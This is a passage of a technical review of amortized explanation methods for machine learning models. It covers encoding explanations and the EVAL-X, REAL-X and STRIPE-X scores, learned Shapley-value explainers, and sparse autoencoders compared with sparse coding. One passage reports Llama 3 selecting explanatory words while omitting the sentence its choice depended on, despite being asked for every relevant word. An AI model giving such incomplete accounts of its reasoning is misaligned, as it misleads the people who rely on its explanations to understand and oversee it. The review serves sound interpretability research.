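The definition applies to any rule that maps inputs to explanations, including a per-instance search. Suppose the search may show one bit and has the exact probabilities that EVAL-X tries to estimate. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the expected log-probability of the label is −0.44 for showing a, −0.69 for c and −1.12 for b, so the search shows a. If c were 0, it would show b. The choice between a and b therefore reveals c, even though no selector or predictor has been trained.

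The limit of one bit causes this, as the average EVAL-X scores show (higher is better).

| Explanation | Bits shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | No | −0.61 |
| a or b, depending on c | 1 | Yes | −0.44 |
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | 2 | No | −0.33 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. A limit on the explanation's size can make that score unattainable, and the highest-scoring explanation within the limit may encode. REAL-X has the same weakness. In an experiment with images made of four patches, a version of REAL-X limited to one patch omitted the control-flow patch on every image.

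Erasure's explanations also encode the answer under this definition. On the ballot of six votes, erasure shows a single yes-vote when the answer is "yes" and nothing when the answer is "no". If each vote is a fair coin toss, the chance that the answer is "yes" is still 50% once we know that one particular vote was a yes. But erasure shows a yes-vote only when the answer is "yes". This is also an example of hindsight bias, because the search uses the answer to decide what to show.

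A search against a fixed and accurate evaluator would never choose the code with one pixel per class, because a black corner pixel leaves every class at 10%. That code needs a predictor that learns from the selected masks. It doesn't strictly need an amortized selector, because a code could also develop if one searched for the best mask for each image separately, retrained the predictor on the results and repeated. Joint training of the predictor causes these arbitrary codes, whereas omitting control-flow features requires only a method that can use the whole input and whose objective favors showing little of it.

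*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a simple method can reveal the answer. It constructs explanations of film reviews from the predicted label alone, without running the classifier on any altered text. One method uses a ratio that measures how strongly each word is associated with the label. With ten words per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the paper's threshold for escaping detection.

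The human test of L2X is open to the same doubt. If a selector predicts the classifier's output and then picks ten words that suggest it, readers will infer that output whether or not the classifier relied on those words.

### Filling the gaps and penalizing the code

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, treat the mask z as a hidden variable in a probabilistic model, whose prediction is an average over masks:

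p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all maximize a penalized likelihood. The three methods differ in how they draw masks, limit the number of features and fill hidden features, and in what they train the predictor on. Senetaire and colleagues class L2X and INVASE as methods that train a surrogate, so the selected features explain the surrogate, and not necessarily the target model.

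Senetaire and colleagues trace the problem to how hidden features are filled in. Constant values such as zeros show the predictor which features the selector hid, so the selector can encode the answer in that pattern. They instead use multiple imputation, in which a generative model fills the hidden features several times with plausible values and the predictions are averaged. The predictor then always receives a complete input. In the ten-class example, it would receive ordinary images that agree with the original in one black corner pixel, and it couldn't tell which pixel that was. They report more reasonable selections with this method, including on new datasets with known ground truth.

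Multiple imputation doesn't remove the incentive to omit control-flow features. If the generative model and the predictor were both exact, the average prediction would be P(y | x_S), the quantity EVAL-X estimates. In the three-bit example with one bit shown, the encoding explanation would still score best.

Puli and colleagues instead penalize encoding directly. Their score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus α times the average information that the choice of features gives about the label beyond what the features' values give. They tested it on pictures with two colored patches on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The color determines which photograph supplies the label, so a complete explanation shows both the color and that photograph.

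| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant photograph without the color (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the answer (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A position that stands for the answer (encodes) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

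ROAR can't distinguish the complete explanation from two of the three encoding explanations. EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but ranks those two above the fixed photograph, which doesn't encode. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below both the complete explanation and the fixed photograph.

Testing a metric on explanations whose correct order is known in advance is also useful outside the study of encoding. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) applied this test to five established metrics for explanations in the form of curves. Two metrics ranked the explanations reliably, one scored a scrambled curve above the intact one, and two systematically scored degraded explanations above faithful ones.

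STRIPE-X can also miss encoding explanations. With exact estimates, a non-encoding explanation of a balanced yes-or-no label never scores below −0.69, the score for guessing from the base rate. An encoding explanation is guaranteed to score below that only if α is large enough. Puli and colleagues used α = 20, which guarantees it for codes that carry more than about 0.035 nats of information. The three-bit code carries 0.10 nats and would score −2.48, but a code that carries less than 0.035 nats could score above −0.69. A larger α would catch more codes, but it would also magnify errors in the penalty, which is estimated by another trained model.

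Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a language model not specially trained as a selector. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that mattered. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The explanations scored −2.78, far below the −0.69 line, even though the prompt had asked for every word the selection depended on.

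## Learned attribution scores and errors on unusual examples

Selectors choose which features to show, while other amortized explainers give every feature a numerical score, usually an estimate of its Shapley value. Because the Shapley value has an exact definition, researchers can compute it for small inputs, approximate it closely for larger ones, and measure how far an explainer's scores are from it on each example. They can then check whether sharing one explainer across examples adds more error on unusual examples than on ordinary ones.

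### The Shapley value of a word

Suppose a review classifier reads the phrase "not bad". Its output depends on which of the two words, if any, are replaced with blanks.

| Visible words | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

Adding "bad" to an empty input lowers the probability by 0.4, but adding it after "not" raises the probability by 0.4. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so "bad" gets a score of 0. "Not" contributes −0.1 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to the difference in probability between the full phrase and the empty input, as Shapley values always do.

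For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. Each further word doubles the number of subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known shortcut works for every model.

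An exact Shapley value can still mislead. The classifier's output depends heavily on "bad", yet the word scores 0 because its two contributions cancel.

Sampling only a few subsets or orders gives unstable scores. Yang, Yin and colleagues ran KernelSHAP several times on the same restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed (*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, 2023). With 200 passes per review, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.16, and the lists of the five most important words shared about one word. With 8,000 passes, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

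### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer on the least-squares problem that defines Shapley values, without computing any Shapley values first. Each training step draws an example, a class and a random subset s of the features. The explainer sees the whole example and outputs a score φ̂ᵢ for every feature. The loss compares the sum of the scores in s with the effect of showing s:

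[v(s) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ]²

The sampling favors very small and very large subsets. The scores must add up to the total change in the output, so FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the features. With "not bad", the only subsets to fit are the single words. Fitting them alone gives −0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", which add up to −0.5 when the total should be 0.3. Dividing the shortfall of 0.8 equally adds 0.4 to each score, which gives the exact Shapley values, 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

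Jethani and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss gives exact Shapley values if the network is expressive enough and has enough data. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the training distribution. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, also point out this dependence on capacity and data. They avoid a separate explainer by training a predictor that outputs Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. Its explanations were more accurate than FastSHAP's, but this approach can't explain an existing model.

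On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 passes per example to match FastSHAP's average accuracy, and the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. The results on images were mixed. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, removing the regions that FastSHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy faster than removing those KernelSHAP ranked highest (an area under the curve of 0.51 against 0.61). But keeping KernelSHAP's top regions preserved the prediction slightly better than keeping FastSHAP's (0.82 against 0.79). KernelSHAP took almost ten hours to explain 1,000 images, while FastSHAP took about two seconds after two and a half hours of training.

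Both methods in that comparison replaced the target model with a surrogate trained on masked inputs. A feature that the target model ignores can therefore get credit if it helps predict a masked feature that the target model uses.

### Learning from noisy labels

Stochastic amortization, the method of Covert and colleagues, computes one cheap estimate of the Shapley values for each training example and fits the explainer to these labels by squared error. The cheapest estimate for "not bad" uses a single random order, so the label for "bad" is 0.4 half the time and −0.4 the other half. Neither label is right. But the expected loss of a prediction g is

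½(g − 0.4)² + ½(g + 0.4)² = g² + 0.16

which is lowest at g = 0, the exact value.

The same argument works for any label. Write it as a + b + n, where a is the exact score, b is the teacher's systematic error on that example, and n is random noise that averages zero. Then

E[(g − a − b − n)²] = (g − a − b)² + E[n²]

because the cross term is proportional to the average of n. The noise adds a constant that g can't change, so the best prediction is a + b. A teacher that always added "bad" before "not" would give the label −0.4 every time, and the explainer would learn −0.4.

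The constant also means that a high training loss isn't a sign of failure. In this example, even a perfect explainer has a loss of 0.16.

Covert and colleagues found both effects in an image classifier. Explainers trained on KernelSHAP estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves, even when each estimate used only 512 passes. Their error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 passes, about ten times as many as the training estimates used. Explainers trained on estimates from a sampling method with a known bias performed poorly. With the same amount of computation, stochastic amortization and FastSHAP were about equally accurate.

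### The cost for rare cases

The derivation uses the expected loss, as if each example had unlimited labels. In practice, each example has one noisy label, and a network that fitted every label exactly would reproduce the noise. The network has to average out the noise across similar examples, and a rare example has few of them.

Suppose the explainer knows the score of a word in ordinary reviews precisely. In a rare group of n reviews, the word's true score differs from the ordinary one by δ. Giving the group the ordinary score has a squared error of δ². Estimating a separate score from n labels with noise variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The separate score is better only if

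n > σ² / δ²

With σ = 0.4, as for "bad" above, and a difference of 0.1, the group needs more than 16 reviews. If the noise were half as large, the group would need more than four. So unbiased noise raises the number of examples an explainer needs to learn a rare pattern, but doesn't change what it would learn from unlimited data.

As in the eleven-example calculation, an explainer with limited capacity may also give rare cases scores too close to those of common ones, even when the labels are exact. Suppose that "bad" has a true score of −0.4 in 95 of 100 reviews and a score of 0 in the five that say "not bad". An explainer that can't tell them apart minimizes its mean squared error by always predicting −0.38. That error is only 0.0076 across all 100 reviews, but it is 0.144 on the five "not bad" reviews.

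Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a real example of this. A classifier labeled a pizza review negative, and a compute-heavy reference method attributed this partly to the phrase "not amazing". The amortized explainer missed that phrase and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Its squared error was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.11 for the dataset. One example can't show how common such errors are.

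Yang and colleagues measured how well different methods reproduce the ranking from a slow reference method that averages over 25 random orders. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second.

| Rank correlation with the reference | Restaurant reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 passes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 passes | 0.51 | 0.60 |
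| KernelSHAP, 8,000 passes | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Amortized explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Reference, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer may miss some important words that are rare in the training data. One suggested remedy is to refine its output with a few random orders sampled for the individual review. On restaurant reviews, two orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64, and five raised it to 0.71. Sampling from scratch reached 0.52 with two orders and 0.69 with five, so starting from the explainer's output added little once five orders were sampled.

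The squared errors that Yang and colleagues report are harder to interpret. On restaurant reviews, the explainer's error against the reference is 0.0000045, while a second run of the reference has an error of 0.0066 against the first. About half of that 0.0066 is noise in the first run, which no explainer could have predicted, so an error far below 0.0033 is implausible. The two figures probably use different scales. Yang and colleagues treat rank correlation as the main measure.

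The three studies by Jethani's, Covert's and Yang's groups all report their main accuracy results as averages over test examples. These results don't separate out errors on rare words, unusual images or subgroups of people in the census data, so readers can't tell from them how much worse the explainers do in those cases.

### Selective Explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues do look at the distribution of errors, because their method depends on finding the bad ones. It works as follows:

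1. Give each example an uncertainty score. One version trains the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measures how much the 20 outputs vary. The other trains a second network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampling estimate.
2. Choose the share of examples that will keep their one-pass explanation, and use a separate calibration set to find the uncertainty threshold that gives this share.
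3. For each example above the threshold, compute a sampling estimate.
4. Replace the explanation with λ times the explainer's output plus (1 − λ) times the sampling estimate.

The weight λ depends on the uncertainty score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the calibration examples into bands of similar uncertainty. For each band, they choose the λ that brings the combination closest to a second sampling estimate. If the mean squared error is A for the explainer and M for the sampling estimate, and the two errors are unrelated, the best λ is M/(A + M). The combination then has an error of AM/(A + M), which is lower than both A and M. For example, A = 0.3 and M = 0.1 give λ = 0.25 and an error of 0.075.

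The tests used census records, news articles described by 58 numbers, Yelp reviews, and Toxigen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. Each dataset had 4,000 examples, with 2,000 for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, since the errors of the two halves must average to the overall error.

| Mean squared error | All examples | Half with the lowest uncertainty | Other half |
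|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | below 0.003 | above 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | below 0.025 | above 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | below 0.07 | above 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | below 0.007 | above 0.057 |

On the census and Toxigen data, the error in the worse half was about eight times the error in the better half. On the news data, the two halves differed much less.

Recomputing 20% of the explanations improved the worst ones on every dataset. On Yelp, the worst 4% of explanations then had a higher rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% had before. The average correlation on Yelp rose from 0.2 to just over 0.3, which is still low. Yang and colleagues reported 0.61 on reviews from the same source, but they used a different reference and computed labels for 25,000 reviews, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained on 2,000.

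The sampling estimate can be useful even when it is less accurate than the explainer. It was less accurate on the news and Toxigen data, so substituting it for the flagged explanations increased the error, but the weighted combination reduced it. Repairing explanations for text takes a lot of computation. Sampling 12 orders for a 100-word review takes 1,201 passes, so recomputing a fifth of the reviews takes about 240 passes per review, averaged over all reviews.

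### Confident errors

The variation among 20 explainers shows how much the output depends on the random seed, but it can't reveal an error that all 20 share. If none of them distinguishes "not bad" from other uses of "bad", they will all output −0.38, and the example will get the lowest possible uncertainty score. The variation also can't reveal errors that they all learn from a biased teacher.

The second version can catch shared errors in principle, because it is trained on measured differences between the explainer and the sampling estimates. On the two text datasets, it identified poor explanations almost as well as an oracle that had access to the true errors. But the error predictor is also an amortized network and can average away a rare error as the explainer does. If it can't distinguish the five "not bad" reviews from the other 95, it will predict an error of 0.0076 for all 100.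 For text, its input is the average of the word vectors, in which a single "not" may be hard to detect.

The model that predicts the explainer's error trains on the same examples as the explainer, whose errors on new examples may be larger. The sampling estimates are also noisy, so the squared difference it learns to predict includes that noise as well as the explainer's error. It may therefore flag an example where the explainer is right but sampling is difficult.

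Squared error can also be the wrong thing to predict. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the explanations with the largest squared errors did not always have the worst rankings. They suggest training the error predictor on rank correlation, or on a mixture of rank correlation and squared error.

All these tests use new examples from the same datasets, so they don't show whether the method would flag a kind of error that was absent from training. Researchers could test this by planting a rare shortcut in the target model, as Schinagl and colleagues did with the white circle, and checking whether the affected examples get high uncertainty scores. A user can also recompute a random sample of the unflagged explanations with an accurate method. If 2% of the unflagged explanations are badly wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

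### Whether the teacher sets a limit

In 2025, Pan, Moniz and Chawla, in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, objected that the quality of the explanations an amortized explainer imitates puts a cap on its own. Their alternative, FEX, learns by trial and error. For each image, a network outputs the probability of keeping each patch. FEX draws several masks from these probabilities, runs the target model on the masked images, and gives each mask m a reward:

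reward = f(m ⊙ x) / (number of patches kept)

where f is the probability of the class being explained. A policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, then makes masks with above-average rewards more likely. After training, the probability of keeping a patch serves as its score. FEX needs neither a teacher nor access to the target model's gradients.

| | FEX, 50,000 images | FastSHAP, 50,000 images | FEX, 1.3 million images |
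|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the top patches are removed (lower is better) | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.322 |
| Accuracy as the bottom patches are removed (higher is better) | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.730 |
| Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.659 |

With the same number of training images, FEX did better than FastSHAP on the first test and slightly worse on the other two. It outperformed FastSHAP on all three only after training on 1.3 million images, and Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to train on that many. FEX's speed is an advantage, but this comparison doesn't show that imitation limited FastSHAP's performance.

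The objection is also too broad. Covert and colleagues showed that an explainer can be much more accurate than its individual labels, so only the teacher's bias limits its accuracy. FastSHAP has no teacher, although Pan and colleagues describe it as relying on labels from another method. It is limited by the definition of the Shapley value, which gave "bad" a score of 0.

FEX doesn't have that limit, but its objective has other problems. The expected reward is highest when all the probability goes to the single mask with the highest reward. The reward is divided by the number of patches in the mask, which strongly favors tiny masks. If one patch alone gives a probability of 0.6, no larger mask can beat it, because two patches can earn at most 0.5. The optimum is therefore close to erasure and has the same hindsight bias. Pan and colleagues motivate their scores as an average over all masks,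 but maximizing this reward doesn't compute that average. Extra terms in the loss and a single pass through the training data may keep the actual scores more spread out than the optimum.

### Unfamiliar data and language models

Yang and colleagues tested an explainer on unfamiliar data. They trained a classifier and its explainer on restaurant reviews, then explained the classifier's predictions on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with the reference fell from 0.61 to about 0.50. It still beat KernelSHAP with 100 passes, which reached 0.46, but by far less than on restaurant reviews. The lead may have shrunk partly because sampling is more stable on shorter texts. Yang and colleagues advise checking explanations of out-of-domain predictions before relying on them.

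A more recent explainer seems to transfer better, though the evidence is indirect. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. Their Shapley scores measure how much each word or image region pulls the answer toward what the model would have said without the image. An explainer trained on noisy KernelSHAP labels takes 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 passes. The researchers combine the scores into a single measure of bias for each example. The explainer's measure correlated with KernelSHAP's at 0.989 on 64 examples from a dataset not used in its training, almost the same as the 0.991 on 84 held-out examples from a dataset it was trained on.

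However, the bias measure depends only on the average word score and the average image-region score. Errors on individual words can cancel out, and the training loss rewards the explainer for getting the combined measure right. An explainer could do well on this test and still miss the one word that decided an answer. The shift was also mild, since both datasets use yes-or-no questions and some training images came from the same collection as the new ones.

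*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a much simpler explainer for language models, called AT2, to estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced a generated sentence. AT2 uses the model's attention heads, components that each set how strongly the model draws on earlier words when producing the next one. It learns one coefficient per head and scores each part of the prompt by adding up the attention that part received from every head, weighted by the head's coefficient. The coefficients are fixed, so scores differ between prompts only because the attention differs.

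Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples, removing random parts of each prompt 32 times, which took 64,000 passes. Explaining 250 examples separately with 256 passes each would take the same number. On average, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each example with many passes. It did similarly well whether its training examples came from the task being tested or from a general set of instructions.

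A shared rule with very few parameters can therefore produce explanations specific to each example, if its input contains enough information about what the target model did. But if an attention head plays an unusual role in one prompt, AT2 still gives it the usual coefficient, and the mistake would barely affect the main results because they average over examples.

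## Sparse autoencoders compared with solving for each activation

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a layer represents or which neurons carry them, whereas the words of a review and a model's attention heads are easy to list. Explaining an internal activation therefore requires a list of the concepts the network can represent and a way to tell which of them are present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the list and predicts in a single pass which concepts are present. Sparse coding, an older method, determines which are present by solving an optimization problem for each activation.

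### Superposition, dictionaries and sparse codes

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one word or one patch of an image, with one number per neuron. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

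One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. So many directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another, but the interference is manageable if only a few are present at a time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate, ignoring constant factors, that a layer holding a million concepts with 100 active at once needs about 920 dimensions if a nonlinear method reads them out, and about 20,000 if a linear method does. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions per layer.

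The learned set of directions is called a dictionary. It rebuilds an activation y as

y ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

where each d is a direction and the coefficients h form the sparse code, which is almost all zeros. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions.

An SAE computes the code with one layer:

h = ReLU(Wy + b)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a coefficient for each vector in its dictionary by multiplying the activation by a matrix W, adding a bias b and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary together to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping the coefficients small. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, keeps only the k largest coefficients.

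Sparse coding has a dictionary but no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the code that minimizes

½‖y − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and λ is the penalty on the coefficients. To learn the dictionary, it alternates between solving for the codes and adjusting the directions. The SAE's encoder is thus an amortized explainer, and sparse coding gives per-instance explanations.

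### Solving for one activation

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- "French": (1, 0)
- "legal": (−0.5, 0.87)
- "question": (−0.5, −0.87)

No text has more than two of the features. A French legal text with a strength of 1 for "French" and 0.5 for "legal" produces the activation (0.75, 0.43).

The simplest encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 0.75, 0 and −0.75, and then sets the negative number to zero. The resulting code, (0.75, 0, 0), misses "legal" because the "French" direction contributes −0.5 to the score for "legal", which cancels the 0.5 from "legal" itself.

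A thresholding solver called ISTA starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats four operations:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation, which leaves a residual.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with each direction.
3. Multiply each result by a step size η and add it to that direction's coefficient.
4. Subtract ηλ from every coefficient and set negative ones to zero.

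With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first iteration adds 0.375 to the coefficient of "French" and subtracts 0.05, which leaves 0.325. The other two coefficients stay at zero. In the second iteration, the residual is (0.425, 0.43) because the solver has subtracted part of "French" from the activation. The residual's dot product with "legal" is now 0.16 instead of 0. Half of that, minus 0.05, is 0.03, which becomes the coefficient of "legal".

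| | French | legal | question |
|---|---|---|---|
| After iteration 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 2 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0 |
| After iteration 3 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0 |
| At convergence | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| True strengths | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The solver finds the right two concepts but understates each coefficient by 0.2, because the penalty grows with the size of the coefficients. At λ = 0.01, it would converge to 0.98 and 0.48. In practice, researchers use FISTA, a faster version of the solver that adds momentum and takes 100 to 300 iterations per activation.

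The solver also depends on the rule that coefficients can't be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients but most SAEs don't, so an SAE needs two directions for an axis such as pressure, one for too high and one for too low. If the example allowed negative coefficients, the code (0.5, 0, −0.5) would reproduce the activation exactly at a lower penalty than the true code, so a perfect solver would report half as much "French", no "legal" and a negative amount of "question".

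### Why one layer can't be exact

The encoder in the example used the dictionary directions as its weights. Training could find better weights, but O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no weights can eliminate the amortization gap. Their theorem covers activations with M dimensions that represent N concepts, with at most K active at once, where K is at least 2. It assumes that M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K), and that the directions are spread out enough for different sparse codes to give clearly different activations. Under these assumptions, a solver can in principle recover every code up to sign, but an encoder with one linear step followed by a nonlinearity must have an amortization gap above zero.

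The three concepts show why. The encoder's linear step outputs one number for each concept, and the encoder then removes the negative ones. For a text that is only French, with strength 1, the linear step must output 1 for "French" and zero or less for the other two. The same applies to "legal" for a text that is only legal. For a text that is both, the linear step outputs the sum of the two sets of numbers. The "French" and "legal" numbers must both still be 1, so each concept must contribute exactly zero to the other's number.

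Applying this to every pair shows that each direction has to contribute 1 to its own number and 0 to the others, so the three directions together must produce (1, 1, 1). But they add up to (0, 0), which a linear step turns into (0, 0, 0), so no linear step can meet these requirements. O'Neill and colleagues make the same argument for larger layers using rank. The required outputs for N single concepts are N independent vectors, and a linear map from M dimensions can produce at most M independent vectors.

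A function from activations to correct codes exists, but the theorem shows that a one-layer encoder lacks the capacity to express it. An encoder with more layers might be able to. LISTA, a network whose layers imitate ISTA's iterations, approximates FISTA's solution in 10 to 20 layers.

The theorem doesn't quantify the gap, and it requires exact recovery of every allowed code. If "question" never occurred, one layer could recover "French" and "legal" exactly, since two dimensions are enough for two concepts. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that one-layer encoders recover most codes with high probability if the codes are random and training starts near the true dictionary. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the gap matters in practice.

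### Tests with synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic 8-dimensional activations, with 3 of 16 concepts active at a time. They scored the results by matching each learned coefficient to a true concept and averaging the correlations across the pairs, so a perfect score is 1.

Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's single layer. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions. When the true dictionary was supplied instead of the codes, the deeper encoder again did about 10% better than the single layer, but optimizing the code for each activation, starting from the SAE's output, did best.

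In the realistic case, each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. The SAE, the deeper encoder, and optimizing each code on the SAE's dictionary now all scored about the same on the codes. So solving for each activation largely lost its advantage when it used the SAE's dictionary. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10% higher. When the researchers made some concepts much more common than others, as in real text, all methods scored lower and sparse coding's lead shrank.

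Three methods were also trained on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 16,896 directions. To score a feature, GPT-4o wrote a description of it based on examples that activated it strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score measures how good those predictions were.

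| | SAE | Deeper encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median F1 over 500 features | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active coefficients per activation | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Features that never activate | 11% | 22% | 0% |

The best method here, the deeper encoder, is also amortized because it takes a single pass. Sparse coding's low score is weak evidence against per-instance solving, because O'Neill and colleagues say that poor training probably explains it and that they hadn't optimized their implementation for this scale. Almost none of the sparse-coding coefficients were exactly zero, so they counted only those above 0.00001. They couldn't explain why the deeper encoder did so much better than the SAE.

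### Whether an encoder can be too strong

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder, partly because of scale (they trained on 8 billion activations) and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so a network isn't doing it between one layer and the next. An SAE's encoder has nearly the same form as a layer of the model, so the two should have a similar ability to recover features from superposition.

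This is a regularization argument, but it differs from the one about hindsight bias. De Cao and colleagues argued that sharing an explainer across examples keeps it from fitting coincidences in individual examples. Bricken and colleagues instead want to limit the explainer to roughly what the target model can compute. A per-instance solver that runs only one or two iterations would also meet that requirement.

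In the French legal text, a later neuron whose weights point in the "legal" direction would receive an input of exactly zero. The solver correctly reports that the activation contains "legal" at 0.5, but this neuron would respond as if "legal" were absent, so the SAE's code would describe its input better. But a neuron with weights (0, 1.15) would receive 0.5 and measure "legal" correctly, at least in texts that aren't questions. The activation alone can't show which kind of neuron the model has.

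O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-layer encoder is too restrictive, because a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They cite the deeper encoder's high F1 as evidence that a stronger encoder doesn't make features less interpretable. This doesn't address Bricken's concern, because a feature may be easy to describe and still have no effect on the model. Testing for an effect would require changing the feature's strength and checking whether the model's output changes as the description suggests. A weak encoder doesn't guarantee that the model uses a feature either, since the SAE learns its own weights and may detect something that no neuron in the model detects.

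### Solving on a finished dictionary

A compromise, called inference-time optimization, is to train an SAE, keep its dictionary and replace its encoder with a solver. Lewis Smith tested this in a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He considers Bricken's concern important but thinks this method is much less vulnerable to it, because the dictionary still comes from an SAE.

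Smith used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. Matching pursuit selects the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, uses that dot product as the coefficient, subtracts the scaled direction from the residual and repeats. On the French legal text, it first selects "French" at 0.75. This leaves a residual of (0, 0.43), so it next selects "legal" at 0.375. The result, (0.75, 0.375, 0), has the right concepts but the wrong strengths, because matching pursuit never revises a coefficient. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the selected coefficients after each step and would return 1 and 0.5.

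Smith measured how much of a one-layer language model's performance survived when reconstructions replaced its activations. At the same number of active coefficients, gradient pursuit preserved significantly more performance than the SAE's encoder did. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly, so the solver couldn't make up for a dictionary with no useful structure. Using the solver also exposed differences between dictionaries that the encoders had hidden. The best dictionary came from an SAE that used 99 coefficients per activation on average, and it remained the best even when the solver could use far fewer. Training with a looser sparsity limit than the one the solver will use may therefore give better directions.

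It is less clear whether the solver's codes are better explanations. Smith inspected a few features by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability. For one feature, the two methods' values agreed closely where the feature was strong but were almost uncorrelated where it was weak. A commenter suggested that the improvement came from uninterpretable adjustments to weak coefficients. But the team found that gradient pursuit did better than keeping the encoder's choice of features and re-optimizing only their strengths, so some of the improvement came from choosing different features.

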